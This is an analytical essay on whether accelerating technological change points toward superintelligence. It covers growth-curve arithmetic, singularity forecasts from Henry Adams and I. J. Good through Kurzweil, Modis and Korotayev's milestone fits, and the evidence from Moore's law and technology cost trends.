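# Accelerating Technological Change as an Argument for Superintelligence

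## The argument from accelerating history and where it came from

Superintelligence is an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual field. People who forecast its arrival use several kinds of evidence, including surveys of AI researchers and the test results of current AI systems. Some forecasters argue that technological change has been accelerating for centuries or longer, that technology drives history, and that the acceleration will continue until machines surpass human intelligence. The idea is more than a hundred years old, and versions of it still circulate among the heads of AI companies. It is a factual claim, unlike accelerationism, the political movement whose followers want change to go faster.

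Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Technological change has sped up over the course of history.
2. Technology drives historical change, and each advance in technology helps to produce the next.
3. The speeding up will continue.
4. If it continues far enough, it brings superintelligence.

People who make this argument differ widely in how confident they are. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a history of the idea from a political science department, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish writers who think the outcome is certain from those who think it is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the milder view in 2009, when he made the outcome conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being technically feasible (steps 3 and 4).

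### What fails if a step is false

If technological change has not sped up, step 1 is false, and step 3 fails too because there is no acceleration to continue. Steady progress might still produce superintelligence one day, but the historical trend would give no reason to expect it soon.

Step 2 makes two claims. The first, that each advance helps to produce the next, gives a reason to expect the acceleration to continue. Without it, step 3 only extrapolates from a past trend, which might have come from cheap coal, a growing population or lucky institutions and could end when those conditions did. The second claim, that technology drives history, lets people use broad measures, such as world output or lists of great turning points, as evidence about technology. If this claim is false, much of the evidence for step 1 is about something else, which also weakens step 3.

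If the acceleration stops, the condition in step 4 is not met and superintelligence no longer follows from the argument, though machines might still reach it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh rejects runaway growth but still expects superhuman machines, which *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) put 30 or 40 years away. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg formalises an even plainer case, sketched by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this model, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low start, crosses the narrow human range and keeps going. People pay little attention while it is far below their own level, so only their awareness of it accelerates.

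If step 4 is false, the conclusion does not follow, even if all the earlier steps are true. Chips, engines and medicines could improve faster and faster forever without anyone building a mind better than a human one.

### Four ways to grow

Much of the dispute over the first and third steps is about what "accelerate" means, and simple arithmetic clears up most of it. As an example, suppose a quantity starts at 100.

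Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it takes 50 years to reach 200 and another 100 years to reach 400.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. At 2% a year, a quantity doubles every 35 years. The gains get bigger even though the rate stays the same. A quantity that starts at 100 gains 100 in the first 35 years, 200 in the next 35, and 400 in the 35 after that.

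In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity itself, so doubling times shrink. If the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never exceeds 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows this way follows the formula 20,000/(200 − *t*), with *t* in years. Its growth rate is 0.5% a year at the start, 1% when it reaches 200, and 2% when it reaches 400. At year 200 the formula divides by zero, and mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity.

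Logistic growth follows an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000 and the yearly growth rate is 2% multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unfilled, growth is 1.8% at a level of 100, 1% at 500 and 0.2% at 900. The yearly gain rises from 1.8 at a level of 100 to a peak of 5 at 500, about 110 years later, and then shrinks.

| Curve | Year 0 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 150 | Year 199 | Percentage growth rate |
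|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (+2 a year) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 498 | falls |
| Exponential (2% a year) | 100 | 269 | 724 | 1,950 | 5,146 | constant |
| Hyperbolic (infinite at year 200) | 100 | 133 | 200 | 400 | 20,000 | rises |
| Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | 100 | 232 | 451 | 691 | 856 | falls |

The hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three for most of the two centuries. At year 150 it has only just caught up with the straight line, and it does not pass the exponential until about four years before the end. Someone living at year 150 could not identify the hyperbolic curve by its size and would have to look at its growth rate.

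Acceleration has a weak sense, in which each period adds more than the last, and a strong sense, in which the percentage growth rate rises and doubling times shorten. Exponential growth accelerates only in the weak sense, and so does the first half of an S-curve, even though the curve later levels off. We can therefore infer very little about what comes next from the fact that the last fifty years brought more new technology than the fifty before.

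Writers on the subject often switch from one sense to the other. Even Fisher and Severini describe the singularity as the point where exponential progress approaches something like a vertical limit, but an exponential curve has no such limit. Walsh similarly complains that many advocates argue only for exponential growth yet still speak of a singularity. Walsh notes that 1/(1 − *t*) becomes infinite at *t* = 1, while 2 to the power *t* has a finite value and slope at every date.

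A rising growth rate is not enough to produce a finite-time singularity. The doubling times must also shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. If they run 100, 50, 33, 25, 20 years (100 divided by one, two, three and so on), the growth rate rises without limit, but the sum of the doubling times does too, so the quantity remains finite at every date.

This bears directly on the idea that technology feeds its own growth. A common way to write that down, which Sandberg discusses, is

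*X*′ = *gX*<sup>φ</sup>

where *X* is the stock of knowledge, *X*′ is how much it gains per year, *g* is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to make more. Dividing by *X* gives the percentage growth rate, *gX*<sup>φ−1</sup>. With φ at one half, knowledge does feed its own growth, and still a fourfold increase in knowledge cuts the percentage rate in half. With φ at exactly 1, growth is exponential. Only above 1 does the rate rise, and then the formula always reaches infinity at a finite date; the hyperbolic example above has φ = 2. Positive feedback, then, is not enough for acceleration in the strong sense. The feedback has to be stronger than proportional.

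Economists have tended to rule out values above 1 because they imply infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, and he seems right. A formula can fit the world well for a long time and stop applying shortly before its singularity, when a factor it leaves out becomes dominant. The singularity date is a property of the formula, and at most a sign that the pattern must break by then. It doesn't show whether progress will jump or stall when the pattern breaks.

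### What people mean by "singularity"

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee or follow. This definition is a compromise among many usages. Sandberg lists nine, and sorts the main ones into accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an explosion of machine intelligence. His list also includes literally infinite progress, which he notes few people, if any, find plausible, and the midpoint of an S-curve. Change starts to slow at that midpoint, so this usage is close to the opposite of what most people expect the word to mean.

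Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reduces the careful versions of the argument to acceleration, a break in history and superintelligence. He also records that there is little agreement on what accelerates. Depending on the author, it is intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output, the density of energy flow through a system, or the spacing of milestones in evolution and history. These are different quantities and need not follow the same curve. Intelligence doesn't have an agreed unit, and a growth rate means little without one because, as Walsh points out, exponential growth becomes a straight line when measured on a logarithmic scale.

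### From Adams to Altman

Accounts of the idea usually begin in the 1950s, but Fisher and Severini begin with the American historian Henry Adams. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams*, he used coal to measure progress. He roughly estimated that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He checked this against steamships. In 1905 a passenger could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

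A doubling every ten years is growth of about 7% a year at a constant doubling time, so Adams's figures show acceleration only in the weak sense. Acceleration in the strong sense appears only where he had no figures. He admitted that statistics failed before about 1820 and that a theorist could assume any doubling time for the eighteenth century, "say a fifty, or even a five-and-twenty-year period". He then proposed a law of squares, remarking that any other formula would do as well. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant seriously. He also allowed that the process might, like a vegetable, reach its limits of growth.

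Five years later, Adams gave dates in his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" (1909), in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divides the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years gives way to a Mechanical Phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. The Electric Phase lasts about seventeen and a half years, to 1917, and an Ethereal Phase of about four more brings thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams added that if the Mechanical Phase ran on for another hundred years, the last phase would end in about 2025. Later writers quote this fallback date because it sounds prescient.

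Neither date is very reliable, because the rule depends on the unit of time. In months, the 300 years become 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the Electric Phase lasts five years and ends in 1905. In centuries, they become 3, whose square root is 1.73, so it ends in 2073. Repeated square roots also approach one year rather than zero (300, 17, 4, 2, 1.4), so phases of about a year each could follow one another indefinitely. Adams got a limit because he stopped at the Ethereal Phase. He was unsure what would come next, and one possibility he named was a very long stationary period.

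The word "singularity" enters the argument through Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalls that they discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. That one sentence is the only record of the conversation. It is Ulam's summary, with no quantity, date or mention of intelligent machines, and it describes only how progress seemed. This is too weak to support Eden's statement that von Neumann forecast a singularity.

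The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the argument. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, at increasing speed. Good called this runaway process an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

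Good's argument would be just as strong, or as weak, if technology had stood still for a thousand years before the first such machine. It does require each improvement to make possible another of comparable size. In Walsh's counterexample, a machine improves itself forever but each gain is half the last, so it goes from 100 to 150, 175, 187.5 and so on without ever passing 200. This is the same halving series that fits infinitely many doublings into 200 years, but here infinitely many improvements add up to no more than one doubling.

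The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the two lines of thought. In a 1983 magazine piece, he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. According to Fisher and Severini, he also claimed that the technical route there could not yet be predicted and was not important. In his 1993 paper for NASA, he gave three mechanisms: the steady acceleration of technology, Good's intelligence explosion, and competition, since nobody would want a rival to build superintelligent machines first. The last is a claim about people rather than growth curves, and it could help make itself true if enough governments and companies came to believe it. Vinge wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

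The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to make history the evidence. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) introduced his "law of accelerating returns", a proposed general law of evolution and technology. In a 2001 essay, he concluded from this law that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The essay claims acceleration in the strong sense, an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. The 100, 50, 33, 25 series above follows this pattern, in which growth is fast but does not become infinite at any date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

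AI executives have adopted the curve and mostly dropped the cosmic history. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published "Moore's Law for Everything" in 2021. Its title extends a regularity about computer chips to the whole economy, and Fisher and Severini quote its claim that "technological progress follows an exponential curve". They find the same reasoning in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Both, in their reading, argue that growth in computer hardware points to a wider pattern that will continue indefinitely. In June 2025 Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff had begun. By July 2026 he was saying "we are now in the singularity", but also that it was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. No year on an exponential curve is mathematically special, so the two remarks are consistent only if "singularity"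 now means a period of very fast change.

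## Counting turning points in history

To show that technological change has sped up over thousands or billions of years, someone has to measure it, and figures for prices, patents and output go back only a short way. Some writers count milestones instead. A milestone is an event that a list-maker counts as a major turning point in cosmic, biological or human history. The method has four steps:

1. Collect lists of milestones from books, museums and experts.
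2. Merge them, so that several dates for one event become a single date.
3. Measure the gap between each milestone and the next.
4. Divide 1 by the gap, and plot the result as the rate of change at the date of the earlier milestone.

If a list puts the Renaissance 539 years ago and the Industrial Revolution 225 years ago, the gap of 314 years gives a rate of about 0.3 milestones a century. If it also puts modern physics 100 years ago and nuclear energy 50 years ago, the rate has risen to 2 a century. But the calculation gives every milestone equal weight. If the recent events are smaller than the old ones, the rate may have risen only because the list-maker applied a lower standard to them.

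### Thirteen lists become one

Those dates come from the forecaster Theodore Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He first tried 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics said the choice could be biased. He then gathered thirteen lists with 302 dates in total. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, and a list the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer drew up for him. Boyer's list ended with the devastation of the environment and the disappearance of humans, which Modis left out because they lay in the future.

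Dates vary widely between the lists, from 13 to 20 billion years ago for the Big Bang and from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago for the human mastery of fire. Modis plotted all 302 dates on a histogram with wider bins for earlier times, and used the peak of each cluster to date one "canonical milestone". He ended up with 28, from the Big Bang and the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

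He chose the widths so that each bin would catch one cluster. Using wider bins for older events tends to place older milestones farther apart. For example, the milestone at 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion, the first trees and the first reptiles, which Sagan's calendar spreads over 240 million years. The last hundred years contain three separate milestones.

Of the twelve lists Modis did not write himself, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century. Sagan had scaled 15 billion years down to one calendar year, so that a second stands for about 475 years. His last eleven entries fall 400 or 500 years apart and so show no acceleration over the past five thousand years. Modis saw that the calendar format had distorted the spacing. He wrote the thirteenth list partly to fill in the twentieth century, and its entries for about 1950 and 1995 appear in no other list.

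To measure complexity, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the gap, the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is a constant divided by the gap, which is the rate from step 4 in other units. He then fitted two curves, with each milestone's number in the sequence on the horizontal axis. The first is an exponential, which on this axis means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before. In calendar time, that is hyperbolic growth. The second is a bell-shaped curve, the slope of a logistic curve, which rises much like the exponential before it peaks and falls.

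The logistic version fitted somewhat better (a confidence level of 70%, against 30%), but neither fit is poor enough to rule out its curve. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise allows the data to be read as either half a logistic curve or the run-up to a singularity. Modis chose the logistic curve, partly on grounds of common sense, and it put the fastest change around 1990. Modis also inferred from this that the universe is about halfway through its life, though 27 gaps are weak evidence for that conclusion.

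### Two lists, one formula

Kurzweil used the same milestones for the opposite purpose. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he left out the Big Bang and plotted the time to the next event against the time before the present. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line, a pattern he called exponential.

Meanwhile, the physicist Alexander Panov was compiling his own list in Moscow of twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the inverse of the gap between successive revolutions, which makes the rise in their frequency easier to see.

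Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted one type of formula to both lists. With *t* as the calendar year, the rates in milestones per year are:

- Modis–Kurzweil list: 2.054/(2029 − *t*)
- Panov's list: 1.886/(2027 − *t*)

With the constant rounded to 2, the first formula gives a rate of 2/200, or one milestone a century, in 1829, 200 years before the end date. The rate is one a millennium 2,000 years before the end date, and one every 100,000 years 200,000 years before it. It doubles each time the remaining time halves. Taken at face value, this is acceleration in the strong sense, with a finite-time singularity at the end. Korotayev points out that an exponential curve, the law Kurzweil drew from these milestones, fits them badly.

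R², the share of the variation that a formula reproduces, is 0.9989 for the first list and 0.9991 for the second, but such high values are easy to get here. The ages in the Modis–Kurzweil list run from ten billion years down to a few, so any formula that makes the gap roughly proportional to the age will reproduce most of the variation. The gap also can't be longer than the age, because the next milestone is also in the past. In this list, the gap is always between a third and nine-tenths of the age.

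R² is even less informative about the date. If we set the singularity in 2000 and fit the same formula to Modis's dates, R² is still about 0.9986, and if we set it in 2100, R² is 0.998. Moving the singularity by a few decades makes no visible difference to the fit for a milestone a million years old, so only the last few milestones constrain the date. Adding a single milestone in 1975, such as the personal computer, would move the best-fitting date from the late 2020s to about 2010.

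*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) uses the same method to fit the reverse pattern, a slowdown after the Big Bang in which the rate falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, with an R² of 0.999996. Korotayev takes this as a deep symmetry between the early universe and life on Earth. It may be one, but any list of events will produce a similar fit if their distance in time from some fixed date grows or shrinks by a roughly constant factor from one event to the next.

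The fits establish that the gaps in both lists shrink roughly in proportion to the time remaining before some date near the present, but not that anything becomes infinite then. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives the same curve from a model in which innovations recombine. The model reaches infinity only when it treats milestones as a continuous flow instead of counting them in discrete steps.

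Korotayev does not expect a take-off in 2029 either. He thinks the date marks an inflection point, after which the pace slows, and that the slowing has already begun, because the similar pattern in world population ended in the early 1970s. Panov later studied the slowdown of scientific and technological growth. So the people who did most of the counting reject the conclusion Kurzweil drew from it.

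### The view from the present

Any such list can be biased because its author chooses the entries. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking points that fit the curve he wanted. Lanier used two examples to show how easily this can be done. A pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. An optimist in the 1960s could have plotted 1776, the American Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements that followed, and concluded that moral progress would reach a singularity in about 1969.

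The bias can be unintentional. Suppose someone in the year 2000 knows recent history in finer detail than ancient history, and picks turning points 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 years ago. The gaps between them are 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 years. Each gap is half the age of the event that opens it, so the rate of turning points is 2 divided by the age, or 2/(2000 − *t*). This formula fits the list perfectly and becomes infinite in 2000, the year the list was made. Someone who chose events the same way in 1500 would have gotten 2/(1500 − *t*) and a singularity in 1500, because the formula depends on how and when the events are chosen, not on what happened in history.

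The real lists look a lot like this one. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 for the Modis–Kurzweil list is close to the 2 that exact halving gives. Each tenfold stretch of time also contains nearly the same number of milestones.

| Years before 2000 | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
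| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | 3 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | 2 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | 2 |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 4 | 2 |

If milestones had arrived at a steady rate per year, about nine in ten would be in the bottom row. Hyperbolic acceleration towards the present would produce an even spread across the rows, but so would list-makers who gave each timescale similar attention.

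The fitted dates allow a rough test. If this habit alone produced the spacing, the singularity should fall in the year the list was compiled, which is about 2000 for Modis and between 2003 and 2005 for Panov. Panov himself got 2004, which fits, by estimating that each phase was 2.67 times shorter than the one before and adding up the series. Korotayev's method gives 2027 for the same list, so the choice of method alone moves the date by 23 years.

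Korotayev's two dates are still more than twenty years too late for the simple version of the objection, because of the most recent gaps between milestones. Modis places a milestone for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor 50 years before 2000. Halving would put the next one in 1975, but his next entry is the internet in 1995. That 45-year gap is nearly as long as the 50-year gap before it, and the formula can only fit it by moving the singularity later. Panov's last gaps are also slightly long. The habit of looking back can therefore explain the shape of the curve and a date close to the present, but the extra decades come from gaps that stopped shrinking as fast as the formula requires. In Modis's case, both of the milestones concerned come from his own list.

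Korotayev initially doubted how Modis and Panov had chosen, described and dated their milestones. He changed his mind because two independent lists gave almost the same formula. Modis worked in Geneva, almost entirely from English sources, while 27 of Panov's 30 sources were in Russian, and they shared no sources. Panov did not read Modis's paper until 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Their lists also differ between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones, Panov has seven, and few match.

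This rules out copying, but both men could still have shared a bias, because they looked back from almost the same year and fewer traces survive from earlier periods. If two lists with different events give the same curve, the curve doesn't depend much on which events are chosen. A general law of evolution would explain that, but so would a shared way of making lists.

The agreement is also looser than the dates of 2027 and 2029 suggest. When Modis applied his logistic method to thirteen events from a book by Richard Coren, the midpoint was around 1860 instead of 1990. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement, though he admitted it was due to chance. Korotayev also concedes that coincidence played a large part in how closely his dates match.

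Technological change did speed up. Archaeologists have found stone tools going back at least 2.6 million years, and remembering the Palaeolithic better would not add anything comparable to the steam engine to the list. But the evidence for the speed-up comes from archaeology, and the fitted curve adds little to it.

### An argument over a chart

In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly in 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum largely agreed with Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* but noticed that its chart of major inventions stopped about thirty years earlier. He extended the line to the previous month. The extended line implied that inventions that overturn whole ways of doing things should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

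Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot, because its time axis cannot run into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. A forecast, he said, should use an ordinary time axis, as he had done for how quickly people adopted technologies such as the telephone and television. He added that an exponential trend never reaches a mathematical singularity, though it does reach "fantastic levels eventually".

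Kurzweil is right about the axis, but Drum had filled in only the last thirty years, which the axis does cover, and not the future. A straight line with the slope of Kurzweil's means that the gaps between inventions are proportional to their age. Inventions a few weeks old therefore have to be about a week or two apart, whether the chart is drawn in 2005 or in any other year. As in the worked example, the singularity always falls at the moment of drawing. If nobody may extend the chart, it provides no forecast, and Kurzweil's case for continued acceleration has to rest on his charts of particular technologies.

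### Milestones that came and went

Modis made forecasts, and enough time has passed to check the first of them. In 2002 his exponential curve gave gaps between milestones of about 13, 6, 3 and 1.4 years, shrinking so fast that every future milestone would arrive before 2026. His logistic curve gave gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years. He has since revised the dates several times.

| Paper | Next milestones on the logistic curve | Missed milestones on the exponential curve | Latest milestone counted |
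|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2038, 2083, 2152 | – | Internet and genome, 1995 |
| 2020 | 2033 | 2008, 2015, 2018 | Internet and genome, 1995 |
| 2024 | 2033, 2078 | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 | Internet and genome, 1995 |
| 2025 | 2050–2052 | – | AI, 2023 |
| 2026 | about 2050 | – | AI, 2023 |

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis (2020) reported that none of the three milestones due by then on the exponential curve had appeared. He took this as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary. The logistic forecast had moved from 2038 to 2033 without new evidence, because Modis now counted the same 38-year gap from 1995 instead of 2000. He thought the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), which grew out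 of a 2021 talk, raised the number of missing milestones to five.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) dates the emergence of AI to 2023 and ranks it with the internet, the transistor and the printing press. That is 28 years after the previous turning point in 1995. The exponential curve gave a gap of 13 years and the logistic curve gave 38. The logistic curve was closer, but AI arrived ten years earlier than it predicted.

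For this paper, Modis built a new list of 14 canonical milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. He reused three of the old lists, added 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he checked, and wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists suggested one or two additions each. He again used time bins that are wider for older periods. The new list dates the domestication of fire to 700,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens*, while the 2002 list put it after *Homo sapiens*, at 325,000 years ago.

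*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, May 2026) gives the full table of milestones. AI is at the peak of the fitted bell curve. Modis expects the next milestone around 2050, a cluster of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and expects it to add less complexity than AI did. He is more modest about the method than in earlier papers, calling it a heuristic, and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue.

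AI's place at the top of the curve is a forecast. Under Modis's definition, the complexity a milestone adds depends on the gap between it and the next one, so nobody can calculate how much AI adds until another milestone arrives. The curve is based on the thirteen milestones before AI.

The fitted peak has also moved. In 2002 Modis found that complexity had grown fastest around 1990 and that the slowdown had begun. The 2026 fit puts the peak between the internet and AI, at about 2015 if we interpolate as he did in 2002. The estimated peak has thus moved forward by about 25 years in 24 years. Its closeness to the present in both fits may be a coincidence, or it may result from judging history from the present.

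Someone else could reasonably have made these revisions differently. In 2020 Modis grouped AI with nanotechnology and bioengineering in a future cluster. By 2025 he had made AI a separate milestone and moved the rest of the cluster to 2050. The 2026 table puts social media and big data in the same 2023 entry as AI, although social media had hundreds of millions of users well before then. If Modis had given social media and the smartphone their own entry in about 2008, the first "missing" milestone of the exponential curve would have come on time. To make such forecasts testable, he would have had to say in advance what would count as a milestone.

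The new list allows a small check on the idea that the predicted date of the singularity depends on when the list was made. A formula of Korotayev's type, fitted to the gaps between the fourteen dates in the 2026 table, becomes infinite around 2038, about a decade later than for the 2002 list. Under a fixed law of history the date should not have moved, but the shift is weak evidence because there are so few points and so many changes between the lists.

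## How fast individual technologies improve

Kurzweil's charts of particular technologies have units, which is an advantage over lists of milestones. To draw one, an analyst picks a measure, such as calculations per second per dollar for computers or lumens per dollar for lamps, collects its value for as many years as possible, and plots the values on a logarithmic scale. On that scale the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, so a quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year forms a straight line, and a higher percentage makes the line steeper.

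The price of solar panels, a well-known example of rapid improvement, has fallen more slowly in percentage terms since 1980 than it did before. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and 82 cents in 2013. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the fall since 1980 at about 10% a year. These figures imply a fall of roughly 16% a year before 1980.

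A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows acceleration only in the weak sense, because the strong sense requires the line to keep bending upwards.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component had doubled about every year since 1959. He expected such a chip to hold 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975, by then at Intel, he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The best-known version, a doubling every 18 months, was not Moore's; he has said that a colleague at Intel got it by combining the two-year rule with rising clock speeds.

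Differences in doubling time have large effects over decades. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi calculated that after four decades, a one-year doubling time gives about 100 million times as many transistors as a three-year one.

Tuomi found no regular doubling in the transistor counts of Intel's processors. In the first decade of microprocessors, the counts doubled about every 22 months. After the 80386 chip of the 1980s, the doubling time was closer to 33 months, and across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II it was about 54 months. Then the counts jumped, largely because Intel had started putting memory, which packs transistors more densely, on the same piece of silicon as the processor.

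He also showed how much freedom people have in choosing what to plot. A 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976, when buyers could first get it, or perhaps to 1983, when it shipped in the largest numbers. Someone who picks whichever date fits best for each chip can make an uneven trend look like a straight line. Moore also changed what he was counting, from the cheapest chips in 1965 to the most complex ones in 1975. Moore's evidence that his 1965 forecast had come true was a chip he treated as having about 64,000 components, though it stored only 16,384 bits.

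Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law had never been valid is stronger than his own data support. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is just over fourteen doublings in 29 years, or one every 24 or 25 months, very close to Moore's revised figure of two years. The popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, would have required about 1.5 billion transistors by 2000. Tuomi's data refute that version and the idea that progress was smooth, but they are consistent with long-run exponential growth.

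In 2003, Tuomi criticised Kurzweil's own charts in "Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change". KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that the two would debate the issue at a conference. Kurzweil also defended his claim of exponential growth in a written reply, "Exponential Growth an Illusion?".

Kurzweil had already said in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that his argument drew on many technologies, not just transistor counts, and did not simply assume that Moore's law would continue. He preferred to measure computing in calculations per second per $1,000, which let him include the mechanical and vacuum-tube machines that came before chips. Irregular transistor counts therefore don't refute his argument, but they don't support it either, because the growth he claims requires doubling times to shrink, and for most of the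 period Tuomi studied they got longer.

The cause of this regularity is also disputed. Mollick (2006) describes Moore's law as the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since chip companies set their production goals by it and then took the results as confirmation. Tuomi denies that it drove the industry at all. If the prophecy explanation is even partly right, the straight line is partly the result of firms coordinating on a target, which is a less durable cause than a law of technology.

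Whether Moore's law still holds depends on what we count. The roboticist Rodney Brooks considers it over after a fifty-year run. Yet Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, compared with 42 million for a processor in 2000, so the count has still doubled about every two years. Nvidia achieved this partly by joining two dies, each about as large as the manufacturing process allows. Joining dies doesn't make transistors smaller or cheaper, and Moore's original criterion was cost. *Moore’s Law, past and future*, on the blog Soft Machines, places the fastest growth of computer power in the 1980s and 1990s.

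### Computing before the chip

Longer records seem to support Kurzweil more. In "Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing" (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. He also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when progress became much faster.

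So the growth rate of computing did rise over the whole period. But a single jump, at about the time electronic switches replaced gears and relays, is different from a rate that keeps rising, because the rate may stay constant after the jump.

In "Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology" (2011), Béla Nagy and colleagues tested whether information technology has improved at a constant percentage rate. They used six data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant rate for all six series but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times.

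This is the best evidence from any family of technologies for acceleration in the strong sense. But a series with one big jump in the middle will also fail a test for a constant rate, so the result doesn't show that the bending continues. The study that reported the result also took it as a reason to ask whether the trends were sustainable. Farmer and Lafond conclude from both studies that a plain exponential may be a reasonable approximation for computers only over fifty years or less.

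### Coal, reactors and candles

Some technologies outside computing have not become cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, coal, the fuel Henry Adams used to measure progress, cost about the same in the 2010s as in 1890. Over 150 years its price has moved up and down by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States has become two or three times more expensive since the first commercial plants.

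Farmer and Lafond tested how reliable such trends are for forecasting. For 53 technologies, they used cost records up to past dates to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Their model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks last, so one that raises the cost in one year also raises the starting point for every later year.

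In the simplest version, with the slope estimated from *m* years of data and the forecast reaching *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The *τ* comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The *τ*²/*m* comes from having misjudged the slope, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. Suppose yearly shocks are about 10% and we forecast twenty years ahead. With five years of data, the typical error is a factor of about 2.7. With forty years, it is about 1.7. Real errors tend to be larger, since good and bad years come in runs.

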